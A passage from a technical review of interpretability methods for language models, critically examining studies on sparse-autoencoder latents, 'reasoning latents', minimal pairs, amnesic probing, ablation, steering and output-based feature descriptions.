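She offers these criteria as building blocks, not a definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to be wrong, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But without a standard of error, it is hard to say what makes a latent's false positives false. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, argues that mutual information can't provide this standard and that an outside interpreter's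 opinion isn't enough. If a model predicts the next token well, it doesn't seem to be making a mistake by its own standard.

Harding also accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a model represents if they always occurred together in its training data and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

### Testing supposed reasoning latents

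Ma and colleagues tested whether latents that fire more on reasoning respond to the reasoning or to the words that usually come with it. To count as a reasoning latent, a latent had to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It also had to not fire on other text containing phrases such as "therefore", and to keep firing when a paraphrase changed the wording but kept the logic.

They used two collections of worked answers, one to difficult maths problems and one to general questions, and compared each with web text from the Pile. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they selected the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$. On the Gemma 3 models, the lists from the two collections had only 11 to 32 latents in common, which already counts against a general reasoning latent.

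Next, they inserted the tokens that most activated each latent into passages that contained no reasoning. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a short sequence. Three tokens are less than 5% of a 64-token passage. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by the largest increase that any method produced, again measured as Cohen's $d$. Here are the totals for the 14 main configurations:

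| Largest increase ($d$) | Their term | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 614 (44%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 167 (12%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 255 (18%) |
| below 0.2, or not significant | context-dependent | 364 (26%) |

In each of the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded at least weakly. The paper's abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the range across all 22 is 43% to 96%. The other eight configurations cover three more models and two other ways of ranking latents.

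They then examined up to 20 context-dependent latents from each main configuration, 248 in total. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each latent's strongest tokens and passages and asked it to guess what the latent responds to. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning passages intended to activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning passages with the aim of not activating it. A non-reasoning passage counted as a success if it took the latent above half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase did if it kept the latent below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each per round and stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three successes of each kind.

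It judged none of the 248 latents genuine, nor any of the 126 from the other configurations. One latent in Gemma 3 4B was highly active on a passage that began by examining the numbers in a problem about Jane's stickers. It also fired on an account of someone stocking a break room with coffee, written with "I", "first", "next" and adverbs such as "thoroughly". When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem without "I need to", the latent stopped firing, though the arithmetic was the same.

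### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such latents. They model the vector for a reasoning passage as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies between passages of reasoning, such as how they divide a problem into steps. The vector $g$ is Gaussian, with an expected squared length of 1 spread evenly over $n$ directions. These directions and $v_1$ are all perpendicular, and the SAE has a latent for each, so it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly if there were no penalty on activation.

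With a sparsity penalty of $\alpha$, the best solution reduces every coordinate by $\alpha/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. (In this simple model, activations can be negative.) The cue keeps a strength of $a - \alpha/2$. The varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{n}$ in each direction, so most of it disappears when $n$ is large. The share of its squared length that survives is

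$$2\big[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\big], \qquad u = \frac{\alpha\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a value.

If $a = b = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, each coordinate loses 0.2. The cue's strength falls to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length for any $n$. The varied part keeps 50% of its squared length if it covers 4 directions, 15% if it covers 25, and about 1% if it covers 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require one latent's property to be a special case of another's.

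The argument assumes that the varied part has no preferred direction. If all reasoning passages shared a direction that reflected the reasoning, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and sparsity would preserve it too. So the theorem explains how an SAE could lose reasoning and keep "wait", but it doesn't rule out a separate latent for reasoning. Ma and colleagues present this simplified model as motivation for their experiments.

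### How strict are the tests?

Chance does little to inflate the results, even though each latent is classified by the best of eight methods. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.063. The threshold of 0.2 is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so fewer than 1% of unaffected latents should pass it with any of the eight methods. Using the best method does make it harder for a latent to avoid being classified as token-driven, since one successful method is enough.

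The weak effects matter more, since without them the range for the main configurations falls from 45–90% to 29–75%. Results also vary a lot between models. Only 1% to 2% of the selected latents had a large effect in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 6% to 8% in Gemma 2 9B.

A significant increase can also leave a latent's activation well below its level on reasoning text. In one configuration with Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 for reasoning text. A few very active latents probably dominate the means.

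In the counterexample test, the researchers measured activations directly, but the same language model proposed the explanation, wrote the passages and gave the verdict. Some of its passages are questionable. In one "non-reasoning" passage, a narrator assembling a bookshelf needs to work out which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for pre-drilled holes, which most people would call reasoning. In another case, the original passage contained a plan for answering a question about AI ethics, and the paraphrase only stated that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. The latent may have stopped firing because the paraphrase left out the planning.

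It is also unclear whether any latent could pass. If a good reasoning latent misfired on 10% of the passages designed to cause false positives, Gemini would have an 89% chance of finding at least three false positives in 50 attempts. But most of the latents failed much faster. Of the 153 for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed at most two, or at most ten attempts of each kind. A latent that misfired 10% of the time would produce three false positives in ten attempts only 7% of the time. Running a latent with a well-understood response, such as the Arabic-script one, through the same procedure would help show how often the procedure rejects a correct label.

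A more basic objection is that a representation can misfire without losing its content. The smoke alarm still represents smoke even though toast set it off, so a latent could represent reasoning and sometimes fire on a recipe by mistake. This is a fair objection to the rule that a genuine reasoning latent must not fire on phrases that merely accompany reasoning, but it requires an independent reason to call those firings mistakes. For the sticker latent, "first-person procedural language" explains both why it fires on the break room example and why it doesn't fire on the paraphrase, while "reasoning" explains neither. Evidence that later layers use the signal as a sign of reasoning could still justify the "reasoning" label, but the activations alone favour the simpler one.

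Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to individual latents selected by contrasting two kinds of text. They don't rule out that some latents respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly. They recommend treating a correlation as a hypothesis to test. That seems right, and their results are good evidence against calling a latent a reasoning latent because it has a high Cohen's $d$.

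### Minimal pairs and paraphrases

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in one property and are otherwise as similar as possible, like the edited sentences in *LinguaLens*. Suppose a researcher has 200 pairs and records whether a latent fires on each text:

| | Fires without the property | Silent without the property |
|---|---|---|
| Fires with the property | 90 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Silent with the property | 6 pairs | 74 pairs |

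Only the 36 pairs in which the latent fires on one text but not the other can show an effect. If the property made no difference, these pairs should split about 18 to 18, with a standard deviation of 3. The actual split of 30 to 6 is four standard deviations from an even split. If the same data were treated as two unrelated samples, with firing rates of 60% and 48%, the difference would be only 2.4 standard errors from zero. Pairing gives a clearer result because it removes the variation between topics.

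In 90 of the pairs, the latent fires whether or not the property is present, so something else in those texts must be enough to activate it. The property affects this latent's activation but would be a poor label for it.

Pairs work best for properties that can change independently, such as the gender of a pronoun. Harding doubts that researchers can often find inputs that differ only in a more abstract property. She also sees a problem with copying activations from one text in a pair to the other, because the model may not correctly represent a property that the second text has. This also matters when comparing activations. If a latent doesn't respond to a change from "he" to "she", the latent may be insensitive to gender, or the model may have linked the pronoun to the wrong person.

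A paraphrase test changes the words but keeps the property. A latent that responds to reasoning should stay active when "First, I need to subtract" is reworded as "Subtraction comes first". If it doesn't, and the paraphrase preserves the property, then its activation depends on the wording.

Ma and colleagues paraphrased the passages that activated each latent most strongly, and almost any change to such a passage is likely to lower the activation. Suppose a latent stays below 5% of its maximum on 70% of ordinary reasoning passages. If paraphrasing simply turned its strongest passages into ordinary ones, its activation would fall below that threshold 70% of the time. This would still show that the latent barely activates on many reasoning passages, but not that it depends on a particular phrase. To test for that, a researcher can write two paraphrases of each passage, one that keeps the suspected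 phrase and one that doesn't, and compare the latent's activations.

### Newly written examples

A researcher can test whether a latent fires on other texts that fit its label by having a language model write some. If the latent doesn't fire on them, the problem could be with either the latent or the label. For example, the label might be "fruit" when the latent responds only to watermelons.

Tian and colleagues avoid this by using example texts instead of a label. For each latent, they collect 15 snippets of text that activate it and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early experiments, adding an automatically generated description of the latent to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

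They applied this to latents from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents. Most scored well. Of 1,347 latents with highly rated explanations, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Chance could explain some of the 82, since a latent that fires on 80% of such texts has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, but it can't plausibly explain the 23.

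Human annotators, who didn't know where each text came from, checked whether the new texts were poor examples. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. So when a latent failed to activate, the text usually still looked right to a person, though the annotators saw only 62 of the failed texts.

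Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Feature absorption, which is also more common in larger SAEs, could be part of the reason.

Tian and colleagues' results exclude latents that fired too rarely and latents that often stopped firing when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they had sampled from the million-latent SAE. They acknowledge that these exclusions favour common latents and simple ones that don't depend on long contexts.

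High sensitivity also doesn't show that a latent responds to a concept rather than to the words that express it. In Tian and colleagues' illustrative example, the latent's snippets and the new texts all mention watermelons, so a latent that responded only to the word "watermelon" would score perfectly. The sticker latent might also do well, because a model imitating that latent's strongest examples would probably reproduce "First, I need to". To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers would have to ask the model for texts about watermelons that never use the word, and for texts that use the word about something else.

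## Does the model use the information that a feature carries?

Even if a latent fires on every text about watermelons and on nothing else, the rest of the model might not use it. To find out, researchers have to measure the latent's effect on the model's output.

### Readable but unused

Suppose a model's vectors have two numbers. The later layers use only the first to predict the next token, and the second is 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere. A probe on these vectors would detect French perfectly, but changing the second number would not change any prediction.

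*Probing Classifiers* traces this problem to the probing method. Researchers train the model on its task and then train the probe separately on the model's vectors, so the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on how the model does its task. The survey describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

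Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by deleting a property from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For a direction $w$ of length 1, each deletion is

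$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w .$$

They did this to the vectors from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. With unedited vectors, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
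| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Part of speech was also easy for a probe to read, but deleting it hurt performance a lot.

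The random deletions are an essential control. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and word accuracy collapses whichever directions are deleted. Most of the damage in the first row therefore can't be attributed to losing grammatical roles. With 12 part-of-speech tags, deleting random directions lowers accuracy by about 4 points and deleting the part-of-speech directions lowers it by 32, so most of that damage is specific to the part-of-speech directions.

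Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion. But they tested only six properties, so a correlation would have had to reach about 0.9 to be significant, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence. That evidence is also limited, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest, and because it could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. This suggests that BERT's last step uses phrase boundaries a little, but far less than one would expect from a probe's accuracy.

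### Ablation: removing one latent

For a single latent, *ablation* means subtracting what the latent contributes. If its activation is $a$ and its decoder direction is $d$, the edited vector is

$$x' = x - a\,d .$$

The researcher runs the text through the model, makes this change at one layer, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the output with the original. Subtracting is safer than replacing the whole vector with the SAE's edited reconstruction, because the reconstruction has errors that also change the output.

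In the toy example, latent A had a decoder direction of $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and an activation of 2.2 at "cat". Ablating it changes the residual stream from $(2, 0.5, 1.6)$ to $(0.68, 0.5, -0.16)$. If only the final matrix follows, and its weights for "sat" are $(0.5, 1, 1)$, the score of "sat" falls from 3.1 to 0.68.

The change also affects other latents. The activation of one with encoder weights $(0, 2, 1)$ and a constant of $-1$ fell from 1.6 to zero after the ablation. If more layers followed, a change in the output might come from the loss of either signal.

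An ablation can also produce a vector that never occurs in normal use. If a latent tracks position in the sentence and is always active, a value of zero doesn't correspond to any position, and the later layers may respond erratically. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another text, keeps the vector more realistic. Comparing the result with the effect of a random change of the same size helps show whether the effect is specific to that latent.

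A small effect from ablating a latent doesn't show that the model normally ignores it. Suppose two latents both indicate French, and a later neuron fires if either is active. Ablating one latent leaves the neuron active, so each looks unused when tested alone, but ablating both switches the neuron off. Later layers may also recover the missing information from earlier tokens. Ablating groups of latents can reveal this kind of backup.

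### Steering: adding a decoder direction

*Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, usually while the model is generating text. This shows how the direction can change the output, but not whether it has that effect at its usual strength.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered Gemma 2 2B with two latents. Latent 9508 in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". At medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with an ordinary sentence about a teacher. At high strength, it mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 in layer 22 raises the scores of words for hair. At a well-chosen strength, the model produced a fairly coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but at high strength it just repeated "hair".

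Strong steering also weakens every other signal. Models such as Gemma rescale the vector to a standard size before most of their computations, a step called *normalization*. Adding a perpendicular vector three times as long as the original makes the total $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long, so rescaling reduces the original signals to 32% of their former strength. If the model then handles grammar worse, this doesn't mean the latent has anything to do with grammar.

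### Neurons that push against the token they detect

It would be natural to expect a neuron that fires on "school" to make "school" more likely in the output. In OPT, the effect usually goes the other way. Voita and colleagues compared the output vectors of token detectors, the neurons that fire almost only on a few particular tokens, with the weights that produce the next-token scores. If $v_j$ is a neuron's output vector and $u_t$ holds the weights for token $t$, the neuron directly changes that token's score by about

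$$a_j \, (v_j \cdot u_t) .$$

For over 80% of the detectors, the output vector pointed away from the tokens that activated the detector. For example, one detector activates on "school" and its variants, lowers the scores of those tokens, and raises the scores of "district", "girl" and "boy".

Suppressing the current token makes sense because the residual stream starts as a vector for that token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons serve to remove the current token's identity once it is no longer needed. If the signs were random, about half of the detectors would point away from their tokens, so 80% of several thousand is far more than chance would produce. But this result comes from the weights alone. The detectors are in the first half of the network, and later layers could change or cancel what they write. An ablation would show how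 much of the suppression reaches the output.

### Latents that change the model's confidence

Some of the dense latents Sun and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B lie partly in directions that have almost no effect on the final matrix's output. The role of these latents isn't clear from the texts that activate them or from the tokens they promote, most of which are uninterpretable and rare in the model's training data.

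Sun and colleagues ablated each latent by removing all information along its decoder direction, then measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token probabilities. Some of these ablations changed the entropy much more than ablations of 50 randomly chosen latents did, and ablating latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Ablating it together with its opposite, latent 13748, made the model more confident.

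A direction that the final matrix ignores can still change the entropy of the model's predictions because of normalization. The direction adds to the vector's length, so rescaling shrinks the vector's other components and, with them, the differences between token scores. Suppose there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 2. Their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. If an ignored component doubles the vector's length, the difference falls to 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the entropy rises to 0.58 nats, while the order of the tokens stays the same.

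To check this explanation, Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the rescaling factor frozen at its original value, and the effect on entropy became much smaller. This is strong evidence because it tests one step of the mechanism as well as the final result. But it doesn't cover the latents in the group that had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers can only speculate about what those do.

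The combined activation of latents 13748 and 14325 also correlates strongly with the entropy of the output. Researchers could have found this from activation statistics if the table had included the model's confidence, but they usually label only the text.

### Latents that describe inputs and latents that change outputs

Arad and colleagues measured how often a latent's inputs match its effects. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's final (unembedding) matrix, a method known as the *logit lens*, and listed the 20 tokens that the direction raises most. A latent's *input score* is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear on this list.

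For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and activated the latent strongly. If the highest-ranked token on the list then has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}} .$$

The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" latent scores 0 and 0.81. In samples of 100 latents per layer from two Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few latents scored highly on both.

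The name "input score" is slightly misleading, because the score measures whether a latent promotes the same tokens that activate it. A latent that fired only on "school" and promoted "district" would score zero, even though its input pattern is clear. We should expect low input scores in late layers, because a model that predicts the next token seldom needs to repeat the current one.

The output score is more useful in practice. Arad and colleagues steered the models with each latent and counted how many tokens from that latent's list appeared in each generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size gave no improvement. Some of this gain is expected because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

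They therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, removing latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31, which are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The "2–3x" improvement in their abstract is relative to the lower ratings that AxBench's creators had reported for SAEs, 0.19 and 0.14. The filtered averages also leave out any concept whose latent failed the filter. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07.

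*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the latents whose activations correlated most strongly with a behaviour did not give the best steering. Latents with directions similar to a probe's worked about equally well, so ranking by correlation can miss useful latents when a property is split among several.

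### Descriptions built from effects

If the text that activates a feature differs from the feature's effect on the output, a description based only on the examples that activate it most strongly will often fail to predict what steering with it does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared such descriptions with those produced by two other methods. One gives a language model the tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises and lowers most, according to the logit lens. The other activates the feature on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

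The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one generated with the feature amplified and one with each of two random features amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

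Descriptions based on examples usually did better on the input test, and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, often by as much as 15% to 30%. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally worked best. But even the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45% to 50% of the time for features in feed-forward layers.

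The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents. The descriptions were similar for 41% of them. For 23%, the effects suggested a broader concept than the examples, and for another 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one latent fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among latents in general.

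A latent's effects on the model's output can also suggest prompts that might activate it if it seems dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma latents with no recorded activations and wrote prompts using the tokens that those latents promote or suppress. This activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was just a start marker and a single token, which is unlike normal text. It isn't clear that the activated latents ever fire in ordinary use.

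The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to use tokens to describe features that no token expresses, such as those that track position. For example, a latent for the 42nd character of a line might promote a newline in one text and have no obvious effect in another.

### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Some latents may affect mainly where the model looks. An attention head computes a *query* vector at the current token and a *key* vector at that token and each earlier one, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query best. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated how each latent's decoder direction contributes to both. If $q_i$ is the query that latent $i$ produces in the next layer, $k_j$ is the key that latent $j$ produces, and $n$ is the length of these vectors, their match is

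$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

This calculation needs no text. Liu and Deng call a latent a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, it would give more than 95% of its attention to just ten latents. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents met this standard, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are hard to interpret because the calculation makes every latent compete for attention with all the others, whereas only a few hundred might be active in real text.

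Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 specialist latents per layer and compared each with a non-specialist latent that fired on the same token. Ablating the specialist changed the next layer's attention more in 93% to 100% of pairs. They measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero if the attention pattern stays the same. The typical ratio of the specialist's effect to the non-specialist's ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers.

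The ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Liu and Deng matched the latents by the length of their decoder directions, but the size of an ablation also depends on the activation. They tested each specialist where it fired most strongly, while its partner only had to be active there. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a partner that fired 1/20 as strongly could have 1/400 of the effect, even if its direction influenced attention just as much. Matching the latents by the length of their total contribution $a\,d$ would remove this problem.

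Still, activation analysis would probably miss this role, because the examples that activate a latent show when it fires, but not that it redirects attention. In Gemma 2, the number of specialists rose and fell every two layers, just as its layers alternate between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, showed no such pattern.

A neuron's weights can also be used to separate its roles. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this with kurtosis, calculated over the vocabulary instead of over the tokens of a text. Kurtosis is high when a direction strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Their method searches for a high-kurtosis direction close to the neuron's weights, hides the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis, and searches again. Fifty rounds produce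 a set of *vocabulary channels*, each of which should correspond to one concept.

In a test of the channels, a language model described each one and wrote texts that did or didn't fit the description. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the channels had descriptions that predicted higher activation of the neuron, compared with 33% to 49% for SAE latents aligned with the same weights and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Descriptions that combined all of a neuron's channels also won two to three times as often as descriptions based on its strongest examples, probably because those examples cover only the concepts that activate the neuron most. Finding the channels requires no text, but to describe them, the language model was also given examples from a corpus of 2 million tokens.

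Removing one channel from a neuron's input weights selectively reduced its response to the matching texts, and removing one from its output weights selectively reduced how strongly it promoted the matching concept. Ordinary ablation would have removed all the neuron's roles at once.
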